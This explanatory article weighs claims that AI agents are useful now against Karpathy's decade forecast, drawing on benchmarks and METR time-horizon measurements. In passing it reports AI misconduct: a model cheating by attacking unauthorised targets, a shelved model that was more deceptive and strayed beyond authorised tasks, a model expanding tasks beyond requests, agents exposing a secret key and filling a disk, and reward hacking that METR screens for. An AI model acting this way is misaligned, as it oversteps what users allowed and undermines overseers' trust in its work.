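# Are Useful AI Agents Here or a Decade Away?

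## What do the two sides claim, and what do they mean by a useful agent?

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly acts with tools and reads the results until its output indicates that it has reached a goal. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and produces more text. During 2025 companies sold agents for programming, research, customer service and office work, and people in the field came to disagree sharply about them. Many programmers used agents every day and found them valuable. But Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later directed AI work at Tesla, said in October 2025 that agents did not work and that fixing them would take about a decade.

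Oddly, both sides were talking about the same products, chiefly two programming agents: Claude Code, from the company Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI.

### How an agent differs from a chatbot

Suppose a web shop sometimes charges customers twice because they clicked "pay" twice. A chatbot can only suggest a correction as text, so a programmer who uses one has to paste in the code that looks relevant, copy the suggested correction into the shop's software and run the tests (small programs that check whether the software behaves as it should). If a test fails, the programmer goes back to the chatbot with the error message.

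With an agent, the programmer types a single instruction to fix the double charge. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code lists the steps that might follow such a request: the agent runs the tests to see what fails, reads the error output, finds, reads and edits the relevant files, and runs the tests again. If the edit didn't work, the agent uses the new error message to try another edit.

The model inside the agent still produces only text. The difference is the scaffold (also called a harness), the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions and runs the loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex. At each step the model produces either a message to the user or a request to use a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The scaffold carries out each request, adds the result to the text so far and feeds everything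 back into the model. The loop ends when the model produces a message instead, and the user takes over again. One instruction can set off hundreds of tool calls. The main product is usually the changed code on the programmer's machine, and the closing message describes what was done.

The loop therefore ends when the model produces that message, whether or not the bug is gone. In Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, Claude stops when it judges that it has finished or needs more information. Someone has to decide how far to trust that judgement, and much of the disagreement about usefulness is about who checks the work and when.

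An agent's memory is also short. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. In a long session the scaffold replaces older material with a summary, and Anthropic warns that early instructions can get lost. A new session starts with a window that is empty except for notes that the agent or the programmer saved to a file.

### The "year of agents" and the "decade of agents"

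In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted on his blog that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year, as Fortune (2025) reported. The same month Kevin Weil, then the company's chief product officer, said at Davos that ChatGPT would move from answering questions to "doing things in the real world for you". He gave modest examples, such as filling out forms and getting restaurant reservations. Axios published the interview as *2025 is the year of AI agents, OpenAI CPO says* (2025). Others also used the phrase "the year of AI agents", including Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia. Marc Benioff of the software company Salesforce went further and promised a "digital labor revolution" worth trillions of dollars.

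Karpathy objected to the phrase "year of agents" months before the famous interview. In *Software Is Changing (Again)*, a June 2025 talk at the startup investor Y Combinator, he said that such talk made him very concerned and that "decade of agents" was more accurate. His reason was the slow progress of self-driving cars. In 2013 a friend at Waymo took him on a half-hour drive around Palo Alto, and the car needed no help at all, so he concluded that self-driving was imminent. Twelve years later, he said, engineers were still working on it, and people were still assisting many of the cars remotely. *Andrej Karpathy on Software 3.0* (Wang, 2025) records the lesson that a product has to work every time, while a demonstration has to work only once.

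In the talk, Karpathy also called for products with an "autonomy slider", so that a user could hand over a little work or a lot, and he wanted people to keep the AI "on the leash". An agent can write a thousand lines of code almost instantly, but he still had to make sure that the code did the right thing and opened no security holes. He himself worked in small pieces.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel conducted the October interview and published the transcript as *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He first asked why this would be the decade of agents and not the year. Karpathy replied that he was reacting to over-prediction in the industry, but he also called the early agents "extremely impressive" and said he used them daily. When Patel asked what would take ten years, Karpathy said, "Actually making it work." He explained that one should think of an agent as "an employee or an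 intern that you would hire to work with you". By that standard, he said, agents "just don't work" because they lack several abilities, including continual learning, which means lasting improvement from experience on the job.

Karpathy presented his ten-year figure as an intuition and did not derive it from data. When Patel asked why it should be a decade rather than one year or fifty, Karpathy cited about 15 years of watching predictions in the field succeed and fail. The problems seemed to him solvable but difficult, and when he averaged it all out, it felt like a decade.

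Press reports differed on what Karpathy thought was a decade away. Çıtak (2025), in *Karpathy*, wrote that functional agents were ten years from viability. Roytburg (2025), in *Did an OpenAI cofounder just pop the AI bubble?*, put artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, at least a decade away. The episode's title suggested the same. The Information stayed closer to Karpathy's words and took him to mean the time until AI could automate entire jobs.

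Roytburg also quoted Karpathy's remark that the industry was pretending its results were amazing when "it's slop" as an assessment of the models in general. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, ties it to the narrower practice of letting agents write large amounts of code with little oversight. Karpathy had just built nanochat, a compact ChatGPT clone of about 8,000 lines, and had found agents unhelpful for it. They were good at routine code that is common on the internet, but they kept misreading his unusual code.

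After the interview he wrote on X that his complaint was mainly about companies "overshooting the tooling" relative to what models could do. He also said he wanted an agent that would "make fewer assumptions and ask/collaborate with me when not sure" (quoted in Coacci, 2025, *As workers fear for AI job cuts*). Part of his objection was therefore a preference about how people should work with AI, which can't be proved right or wrong by later measurements of ability.

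### Two meanings of "agent"

The clearest reply came from Simon Willison, a software developer who writes a widely read blog on large language models (LLMs). Willison had avoided the word "agent" for years because nobody agreed on what it meant. He once collected 211 definitions on Twitter and had a model sort them into 13 groups. A month before the interview, in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (Willison, 2025), he settled on this definition: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." The alternative he liked least defined agents as replacements for human staff, which he called science fiction.

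Willison (2025) accepted 2025 as the year of agents the day before the interview came out. He pointed out that Karpathy was using a different definition. He agreed that agents that learn continually and replace people were definitely not arriving in 2025, but said that coding agents that run tools in a loop were "here already".

The two men agreed about agents meant to work like hired employees, though for somewhat different reasons. Karpathy listed missing abilities, which he expected engineers to supply in time. Willison emphasized accountability. He argued that a person can take responsibility for an action and learn from a mistake, whereas it makes no sense to put a program on a performance improvement plan. A more capable model would not obviously solve this problem.

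In its press pack for an October 2025 event, OpenAI defined an agent as a system that "can do work independently on behalf of the user" (Willison, 2025). This did little to clarify the term, because the definition covers both a program that books a table and software that does an accountant's job.

### Four standards of usefulness

Even people who agree on what an agent is may disagree about when one counts as useful. Its usefulness depends on how much of the work a person still has to do. The table applies four standards of usefulness to the web shop's double charge.

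| Standard | What it requires | The double charge |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised use | An agent helps a person who watches and corrects it as it works. | The programmer approves each edit and steps in when the agent changes the wrong file. |
| Checked delegation | An agent does a whole task alone and a person checks the result. | The programmer hands over the bug report, does something else, and later reads the proposed fix before accepting it. |
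| Unchecked completion | People use an agent's result on a bounded task without checking it. | The fix goes live in the shop and nobody reads it first. |
| Employee standard | An agent can hold a job over months, learning and taking responsibility as a hired person would. | The agent runs the shop's payment software for a year. It spots double charges in customer complaints, remembers why an earlier fix failed, and answers for the refunds. |

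Products for both supervised use and checked delegation were on sale in 2025. In *2025*, a review of the year, Willison (2025) notes that most coding agents by default asked the user to confirm almost every action, a strict form of supervised use. He also describes agents that one can "prompt and forget", which work on a remote machine and return a pull request, a proposed change that a person can review before it enters the main code. He often started several from his phone. Outside programming, Coacci reports that the consulting firm McKinsey applied checked delegation to one process, building an agent to handle incoming project proposals. A person still had to check the agent's output, but the time needed to review a project fell from 20 days to two.

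Under the supervised-use standard, an agent is useful if it saves more time than people spend watching it. Under checked delegation, it is useful if checking the work is quicker than doing it. Unchecked completion requires mistakes to be rare or have minor consequences. The employee standard also requires learning and responsibility, which no single bug fix can test.

An agent might also book a restaurant table with nobody checking, yet hinder an expert who watches its every step on a program like nanochat. It would then meet a demanding standard on easy work but fail a lenient one on hard work. A claim that agents are useful is therefore incomplete without both the standard and the kind of work.

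### Which standard each side had in mind

The industry's slogan covered at least two standards. Weil's examples, forms and reservations, are bounded tasks that a user would want to hand over whole, so his claim falls under checked delegation or unchecked completion. Altman's claim was much larger. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, takes it to mean that a manager could assign projects to an agent as to a human employee. Altman's description of agents that "materially change the output of companies" supports that reading.

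Karpathy denied that agents met the employee standard. He accepted that they were useful under supervision, since he relied on them every day, except for nanochat. He resisted unchecked completion, at least for software, and in the June talk he insisted on keeping humans in the loop. Willison said agents were useful for supervised use and checked delegation in coding, and also for search. He was as firm as Karpathy in denying that they met the employee standard.

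So "agents are useful now" and "agents are a decade away" can both be true. An agent may be able to fix the double charge this afternoon, with a programmer reading the result, but not to look after the payment system for a year. We also can't infer much about one standard from evidence on another. Newport describes OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent spending fourteen minutes failing to pick a value from a drop-down menu on a real estate website. That failure counts against Weil's prediction about everyday errands but has no bearing on Willison's pull requests. Similarly, a long run of good pull requests would not show that an agent can hold a job.

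Some of the dispute remains once the definitions are clear. Altman and Karpathy both meant something like a hired worker, but their forecasts for its arrival were as much as ten years apart. Palazzolo and Muppidi later called Altman's forecast overly optimistic in *What Went Wrong With OpenAI’s Year of Agents?*. Mowshowitz objected to Karpathy's forecast because he thought a decade was "an eternity" for agents. He suspected that Karpathy's definition demanded something close to AGI, for which ten years would be slow but less strange. He also doubted the slogan, which he thought was defensible only for coding. Wiblin recounts that Karpathy took a far more favourable view of agents within two months.

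As of December 2026, supervised and delegated programming is routine. Claude Code now defaults to a mode in which a classifier, rather than the programmer, screens most of the agent's actions. Agents have also become much better at operating ordinary software through the screen, mouse and keyboard. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests that skill, and took roughly 40 minutes per task. Whether agents meet the employee standard is still disputed, although Latent Space reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called GPT-6 Astra the automated AI research intern he wanted.

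## Which abilities were agents said to lack, and which do they still lack?

In the October 2025 interview with Patel, Karpathy listed what kept agents from doing an intern's job. He said the models lacked intelligence, handled images and other non-text material poorly, and couldn't operate a computer as an office worker does. They also had no continual learning: "You can't just tell them something and they'll remember it."

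By December 2026 the models had improved on these weaknesses by very different amounts, most in intelligence and least in continual learning. Poor judgement about what a user wants now causes many of the complaints, though it was not on the list.

### What the ten-year figure was worth

Karpathy based his forecast on an average of his experience with past predictions, without estimating how long each missing ability would take. Such an average can help correct for enthusiasm, and he had been too early himself. At OpenAI, he worked on an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse, as part of a project called Universe. The agent pressed keys and clicked more or less at random, so it almost never earned a reward and had almost nothing to learn from. In his view, the project needed a language model first, and nobody had one yet.

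But the average is a poor guide to any single ability, and an employee needs all of them at once, so the date depends on the slowest one to arrive. Karpathy also told Patel that he had lived through two or three sudden shifts that changed how the whole field looked, and that he expected more. An average can't give a precise date if such shifts are likely. His figure is best treated as an experienced engineer's guess that several hard problems remained, with a wide margin of error on both sides.

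He also gave a more specific, testable reason for his long forecast. Agents were "not very good at code that has never been written before", he said, and people who build new AI models have to write that kind of code. He therefore doubted that AI would soon speed up its own development.

### Intelligence and multimodality

"Enough intelligence" is too vague to test, but the models have clearly become much better at problems whose answers can be checked. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. The model also helped prove that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 186 apart. The best proven figure had been 246 for more than a decade, until Julia Stadlmann recently lowered it to 240. No one had published the proof of 186, so the model can't have copied it. The complaint that models only do well on familiar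 material no longer holds, at least in mathematics.

Karpathy's narrower point about AI research has held up better. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) reports early results from a test called InnovationEval and concludes that AI cannot yet automate this work.

Multimodality has improved too. ScreenSpot-Pro tests whether a model can locate a button or icon in a screenshot of professional software. GPT-6 Astra scored 92.7% without extra tools, against 76.9% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test of reading sheet music, where 1 is a perfect transcription, the score rose from 0.19 to 0.84. These are OpenAI's own figures, but tests in which models complete whole tasks on a computer also suggest that visual perception is no longer the main obstacle. In June 2026, the older GPT-5.5 did about as well on tasks that required visual precision, such as rebuilding a part in design software,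 as it did on the other tasks.

### Computer use

The original OSWorld, a widely used test of computer use, has tasks that typically take a person about two minutes. By mid-2026, the best agents completed around 80% of them. *OSWORLD 2.0* (Mengqi Yuan and colleagues, 2026) introduced a much harder set of 108 tasks, with a median task that takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours.

One task is to file an expense claim. The agent has to read the company's guidelines, collect receipts from an email inbox, match them with charges on a bank account and find the employee's details in an earlier report. Then it has to enter everything into an old-fashioned company portal. While it works, a new email arrives that changes the claim. The agent is also supposed to notice that some of the evidence is inconsistent and ask the user, played by another language model, about it before submitting.

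Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average and are scored in two ways. The partial score is the average share of checkpoints that an agent passes. The strict score, which Epoch AI uses in its chart of the results, counts only the tasks on which an agent passes every checkpoint. An expense claim with the right total but one missing receipt would earn most of the partial credit and nothing on the strict score, and an accounts department would probably reject it.

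Agents' partial scores are much higher than the share of tasks they finish. In June the best agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, had a partial score of 54.8% but finished only 20.6% of the tasks. The 72.6% that OpenAI published for GPT-6 Astra in September is also a partial score, and it covers only the tasks that work without internet access. On the public leaderboard, which Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* reproduces, one run of Claude Opus 5 had a similar partial score of 73.1% and finished exactly a third of the tasks.

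Astra's speed is more impressive. In OpenAI's simulations GPT-5.6 Sol needed nearly twice as long, about 75 minutes per task, and scored lower.

Claude Opus 5 had the best strict score on the leaderboard in early December 2026, at 44.3%, and a partial score of 77.7%. Its strict score was more than twice the best result in June. A second run of Opus 5 at the same effort setting finished only 31.4% of the tasks, so the top score may somewhat overstate what the model can do. The leaderboard doesn't include GPT-6 Astra, its successor GPT-6.2 Astra, or Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic reported 41.7% for the slightly older Fable 5.1, but Steel, a site that collects such results, notes that Anthropic had modified the tasks and the grading.

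Cost has also been a problem. The June run of Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per task, whether or not the agent finished. Simular, a company that helped write the benchmark, has since reported finishing 28% of the tasks at $15.70 each.

Agents did much worse on longer tasks. In June, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 finished between 20% and 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No agent in the comparison finished any task that takes a person more than about two and three quarter hours.

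Yuan and colleagues found that agents forgot conditions in the instructions, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked the user, and did not check their results. Clicking and typing rarely caused the failures. The agents spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from mistakes. Karpathy's statement that agents "can't do computer use" is therefore out of date if it refers to operating the mouse and keyboard, but agents still fail more often than not to finish an hour or two of office work correctly.

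### Continual learning

Patel made the case for the last item on the list in a June 2025 essay, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*. He argued that people are valuable at work more because they build up context, examine their failures and improve with practice than because of their raw intelligence. A model may do better than a new colleague on the first day, but it doesn't improve from there. Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving the next one written notes on what went wrong. Nobody would learn to play that way, however good the notes were. He concluded that even a very capable model would remain hard to employ because it couldn't be trained on the job. He has since shortened his forecasts considerably.

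The problem comes from how models store information. A model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, hold what Karpathy called a "hazy recollection" of the training text. The context window holds the current session in detail. According to Patel, the weights of Meta's Llama 3 store about 0.07 bits of information for each token (a word or part of a word) the model read in training. Each token in the context window takes up about 320 kilobytes, roughly 35 million times as much. Karpathy compared the context window to a person's working memory. He suggested that people turn some of the day's experience into lasting changes in the brain during sleep, and that models have no such phase. Each new session starts from the same weights.

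One substitute is a note that later sessions can read. Suppose the web shop's agent discovers that an earlier fix for the double charge failed because the bank's system repeats any request that takes too long. The agent can save this in a note. Notes work well for facts like this, but less well for skills that are hard to put into words, such as telling which warnings in the shop's records are serious.

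A longer context window lets an agent keep more of a project in view. In one of OpenAI's tests, a model has to find a particular one of eight similar items hidden in a long text. With texts of half a million to a million tokens, GPT-6 Astra scored 96%, up from 74% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Repeatedly summarizing full windows in Codex tended to lose details such as why a fix had failed, so OpenAI now lets Astra keep notes from one window to the next and search older windows. This helps with a long project, but the agent won't do better on the next one unless it carries over something useful.

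Retraining changes the weights and can teach skills, but a company normally retrains one model for all its customers, and that model will not know the web shop's peculiarities. Karpathy imagined adding a small set of weights for each person. He also thought the usual method, reinforcement learning, extracts very little from experience. If a model solves a mathematics problem in three of a hundred attempts, training reinforces every step of those three, including the wrong turns. A year of looking after payment software would provide far fewer clear successes and failures than a set of mathematics problems.

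### Two tests of learning

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) tests whether notes can make up for the missing ability. The researchers chose Earthborne Rangers, a game obscure enough that models were unlikely to know good strategies from their training. The player explores a wilderness and can reach up to 21 objectives in the part that the test covers. One game takes a person two to four hours. The agents played 10 or 30 games, took notes, and knew that only the last fifth would count.

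In July 2026 Epoch AI found that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro learned almost nothing during a test. They scored about as well at the end as at the beginning, far below an expert's 20 objectives. They kept making the same tactical mistakes and tried few of the possible card decks. A strategy guide from the researchers helped them reach only 2 to 3.5 more objectives, though a more detailed guide later helped more.

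This finding is already partly out of date. Epoch AI reports that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts in September, but did so by exploiting one overpowered card. Epoch AI has since banned the card, although the best human player in its tests had used it too.

A model can also score well without learning, because it may be good at the game from the start. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* therefore compares agents that get ten games with agents that get two. In July, the extra practice made no measurable difference or lowered scores. By October, it produced modest gains, with Claude Opus 5.5 completing five more objectives in one version of the test and other leading models completing two or three more.

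The test results may also understate what agents can do. Generality Labs, which Epoch AI hired to audit the test, argued that its setup holds back learning. The auditors also found that the agents' notes often contained contradictions and were full of irrelevant anecdotes. Epoch AI declined to force the agents to tidy their notes because it regards keeping good notes as part of the ability being tested.

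ARC-AGI-3 seems to give the opposite result. It consists of small games without instructions, in which the player must discover what the controls do, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. The score depends on how few actions the player needs. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 99.9% and, on 96% of the levels, used fewer actions than the median person who completed them. So it can learn an unfamiliar environment quickly.

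ARC-AGI-3 measures how well an agent comes to understand a small, predictable world while playing in it, whereas EBR-bench measures whether an agent does better after many hours of play, when it has only notes and summaries of most earlier games. An employee needs both kinds of learning, but the complaint about continual learning concerns the second.

The memory problem also seems to affect the ARC results. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a scaffold that preserved the model's hidden reasoning between steps and summarised long sessions, but 62.7% with a simpler scaffold, in which it had to rely on the notes it chose to keep. GPT-6.2 Astra has since scored 100% and 70.3% under the same two conditions. The difference suggests that agents are still much better at learning something than at writing down what they will need later. ARC Prize warns that the games are far simpler and more closed than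 the real world, and doesn't regard the result as AGI.

Adding tools and instructions can also make an agent worse. Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* adds tools, skills and specialist helper agents in stages, without changing the model. Agents sometimes failed at tasks they had solved before. Adding a new instruction after every mistake may therefore not turn an agent into the equivalent of an experienced colleague.

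These tests show that agents in late 2026 can write down what they are told and find it again, so Karpathy's "you can't just tell them something" was too strong as a description of them. It is much less certain that they will get better at a job over time. None of the tests lasts for months, so they can't show whether an agent would.

### Judgement

Karpathy did not include judgement in his list of abilities that agents lack, but poor judgement played a large part in his trouble with them on nanochat. He had written his own routine to synchronize eight processors during training. The agents kept recommending the standard one, which he had deliberately left out.

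Agents had similar lapses in the OSWorld tests. One noticed that the computer had about 398 megabytes of disk space left and then downloaded 372 megabytes of audio files, which filled the disk. Another uploaded a project and exposed a secret access key stored in one of the project's files.

OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra as a large improvement. The company says the model fills in routine gaps itself and asks questions when the answer could change the outcome. In one OpenAI test, models faced a very difficult or impossible hacking task and could cheat by attacking something outside the authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did.

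OpenAI shelved the planned October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend. Reuters (September 2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, cited the Wall Street Journal's report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

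GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, and many users found it brilliant but hard to work with. Mowshowitz credits it with "very high intelligence" and "very low wisdom". He writes that it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and often expands tasks beyond what the user asked for. Every, a company whose 30 employees test new models on their own work, reported that nobody who tested Astra switched back to it. Every also found that, in coding, the model stopped too soon when asked to build something from start to finish. Sam Altman conceded that OpenAI had "more work ahead" on making the models nice to work with.

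These are collected impressions, not a controlled study, and they aren't unanimous. Several people who work on mathematics praised the model. Others got good results by having a second model assign it narrow tasks and supervise it. The research firm SemiAnalysis found a large improvement on its own alignment measure, partly because Astra asked for permission before acting in healthcare and insurance tasks. Still, a model can evidently become more intelligent without getting better at understanding instructions.

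A related problem is getting models to admit ignorance. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge on which models may decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) gives a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. The firm's October results put Claude Opus 5.5 at 50%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% and Gemini 4 Argon at 4%.

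These rates differ from the share of all answers that are wrong, because a model that knows more has fewer occasions to guess. A model can also have a low rate without being knowledgeable. But the rates vary widely among leading models, which suggests that frequent guessing is not inherent to the technology and that developers can reduce it if they make it a priority.

When an agent guesses under checked delegation, the reviewer has to find the one invented detail in a long and otherwise good piece of work. Nobody catches the guess under unchecked completion, which is one reason Karpathy's "march of nines", the slow climb from 90% reliability to 99% and beyond, matters so much for that standard.

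The table lists each ability with the standard of usefulness that it now limits most.

| Ability | October 2025 | December 2026 | Standard it limits most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Good at routine code, weak at code that nobody had written before | Helps to prove new mathematics; can't yet automate AI research, according to Owen | Employee standard, in research jobs |
| Multimodality | "Not multimodal enough", according to Karpathy | Finds most items on a complicated screen | None in particular; seldom the main obstacle |
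| Computer use | Could fail at a drop-down menu | Finishes at best 44% of tasks with a median length of 1.6 hours | Checked delegation and unchecked completion, in office work |
| Continual learning | Each session started afresh, apart from saved notes | Better notes and longer memory; modest gains from practice | Employee standard |
| Judgement | Pressed standard methods on a user who had rejected them | Varies greatly between models, and newer ones are not always better | Unchecked completion |

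## How fast is the length of task that agents can finish growing?

The longer an OSWorld task takes a person, the less often agents finish it. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, uses the same relationship to measure progress. It estimates an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task the agent can finish with a given probability, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs. On software tasks, the best agents' horizon rose from under four minutes in March 2023 to about 12 hours in February 2026. It has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and slightly more often than every four and a half months since 2023.

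If either rate holds, agents will be able to finish year-long software tasks by about 2030, well before Karpathy's decade is over. But METR's tasks are tidier than most work, and the horizons look much shorter in the figures AI companies have published about their own use of agents.

### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. One of the hardest resembles the web shop's double-charge problem. The programmer has to write code that processes payments from different time zones and in different currencies while avoiding duplicates. *The latest AI scaling graph*, a critical post on the psychologist Gary Marcus's blog, notes that the specification is 3,000 words long and that the average expert time in METR's data is 23 hours and 37 minutes.

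METR measures the length of most tasks by paying people to do them as quickly as they can. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these people have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, a kind of average that one very slow attempt doesn't distort much. Where it has no reliable timings, it uses estimates.

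Each agent then makes six attempts at every task, and a program scores the results. METR's staff check suspicious attempts for reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the scoring program without really doing the task. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that gives the probability of success for a task of any length:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, p(t) is the predicted probability that the agent succeeds, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half. METR fits h and β to the agent's successes and failures.

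*AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* puts the 50% horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at roughly 16 hours, and Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) puts the model's 80% horizon at four hours. Together these imply a β of about 0.69, which means the odds of success halve whenever a task gets twice as long. On that curve the model succeeds in two thirds of its attempts at eight-hour tasks and one third at 32-hour tasks. It would get the payment code right about 40% of the time.

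The horizon measures the difficulty of the task, though people often take it for the length of time an agent can keep working. Agents that succeed are typically several times faster than a person. The chance of success also varies among tasks at the horizon. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A programmer who has learned which tasks an agent reliably finishes can delegate them with much more confidence than a 50% success rate would justify.

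### The measurements so far

In early 2026 METR moved to a larger set of 228 tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1, which all the figures in the table use. The intervals show roughly how much an estimate might change if METR drew a new set of similar tasks.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
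| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Spring 2026 | about 16 h or more | Beyond the reliable range |

Many articles give GPT-5's horizon as 2 hours and 17 minutes, which is METR's estimate from the original tasks. The new tasks raised the estimate for the same model by 55%. Comparing the old figure for GPT-5 with the new one for Opus 4.6 therefore exaggerates the progress between them.

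The change of tasks also shortened the estimated doubling time. On the original tasks, METR found a doubling time of 196 days for 2019 to 2025, which it rounds to seven months. On the new tasks, it found 131 days, or 4.3 months, for the period since 2023, with an interval of 107 to 161 days. About half of the difference comes from measuring only since 2023, since the original tasks gave 165 days for that period. The rest comes mostly from the new tasks, on which GPT-4 did worse than before and GPT-5 did better. For the period since 2024, METR's estimate is 89 days.

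There is reasonable evidence that progress sped up after 2023, but the estimated size of the change depends partly on which tasks METR happened to add. The horizon grows a little more than threefold each year if it doubles every seven months, and almost sevenfold if it doubles every 4.3 months.

### Why readings above 16 hours are unreliable

To find the 50% point, METR needs tasks that an agent fails as well as tasks it completes. By 2026, METR was running out of tasks hard enough for the best agents to fail. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those.

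Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left little basis for an upper limit on its ability. Its interval ran from about 5 hours to 66. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," wrote David Rein of METR. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who also works at METR, didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally either. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The 16-hour estimate for Mythos Preview therefore shows little more than that the model had reached the top of the scale.

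On 20 November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which tested public models on much longer tasks relevant to AI research. Faisal (2026) reports the main results in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information. Recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

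This is close to what the earlier trend predicted. Starting from 16 hours in March 2026, doubling every 4.3 months gives about 42 hours in September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The match is partly luck, because the 16-hour reading was very uncertain and METR has since changed the tasks. The lengths of the added tasks are also estimates, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

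### What the trend implies if it continues

The time until agents can finish tasks of a given length is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings needed, which is log₂(target length ÷ current horizon). A working month has about 167 hours and a working year about 2,000, so from a horizon of 16 hours, agents need 3.4 doublings to reach a month and 7 to reach a year.

| Starting point | Doubling time | Month-long tasks | Year-long tasks |
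|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours in March 2026 | 4.3 months | 15 months (mid-2027) | 30 months (autumn 2028) |
| 16 hours in March 2026 | 7 months | 24 months (early 2028) | 49 months (spring 2030) |
| 40 hours in September 2026 | 3.6 months | 7 months (spring 2027) | 20 months (spring 2028) |

Errors in the starting point matter much less than errors in the doubling time. The two ends of the interval for Opus 4.6 differ by a factor of twelve, but that is only 3.6 doublings, or about 16 months of growth at a doubling time of 4.3 months. Agents would need a decade to reach year-long tasks only if the doubling time lengthened to about 17 months, more than twice the longest that METR has reported.

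Karpathy's forecast is therefore hard to defend if applied to the kind of task METR measures. But he was talking about employees, and a year-long task is not the same as a year in a job. METR counts only coherent pieces of work that can't easily be split up, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks, not as a thousand-hour task. Much of a job also consists of short tasks, but they depend on what the person learned from earlier ones, on colleagues, and on changes in what the employer wants.

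A horizon of 2,000 hours would be very strong evidence that people can delegate work to agents and check it, at least where a program can do most of the checking. At a 50% success rate, it would be little evidence that agents can complete work unchecked, and an agent could reach it without getting any better at a job through experience.

### The dispute over human baselines

METR measures a task's length by how long it takes capable contractors who didn't know the code beforehand. It compares them to new hires or freelancers and says that its times probably overstate what a professional would need in everyday work. Naam reports estimates that an expert in the task's specific field could be up to ten times as fast. If the web shop's own payment specialist could write the 24-hour payment code in three hours, an agent that writes it saves the shop three hours of work.

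In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin adds that the sample of people was very small and biased. He concludes that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of office workers.

METR's method also errs in the other direction, giving agents too little credit, because it averages only the successful human attempts. Suppose five programmers try a task and only the two best finish it, in six hours each. METR records six hours, although a typical programmer would have needed longer or never finished.

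*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous blogger, estimated the size of such errors. Counting the failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If METR's times were all too long or all too short by as much as people typically differ, the horizons would move up or down by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

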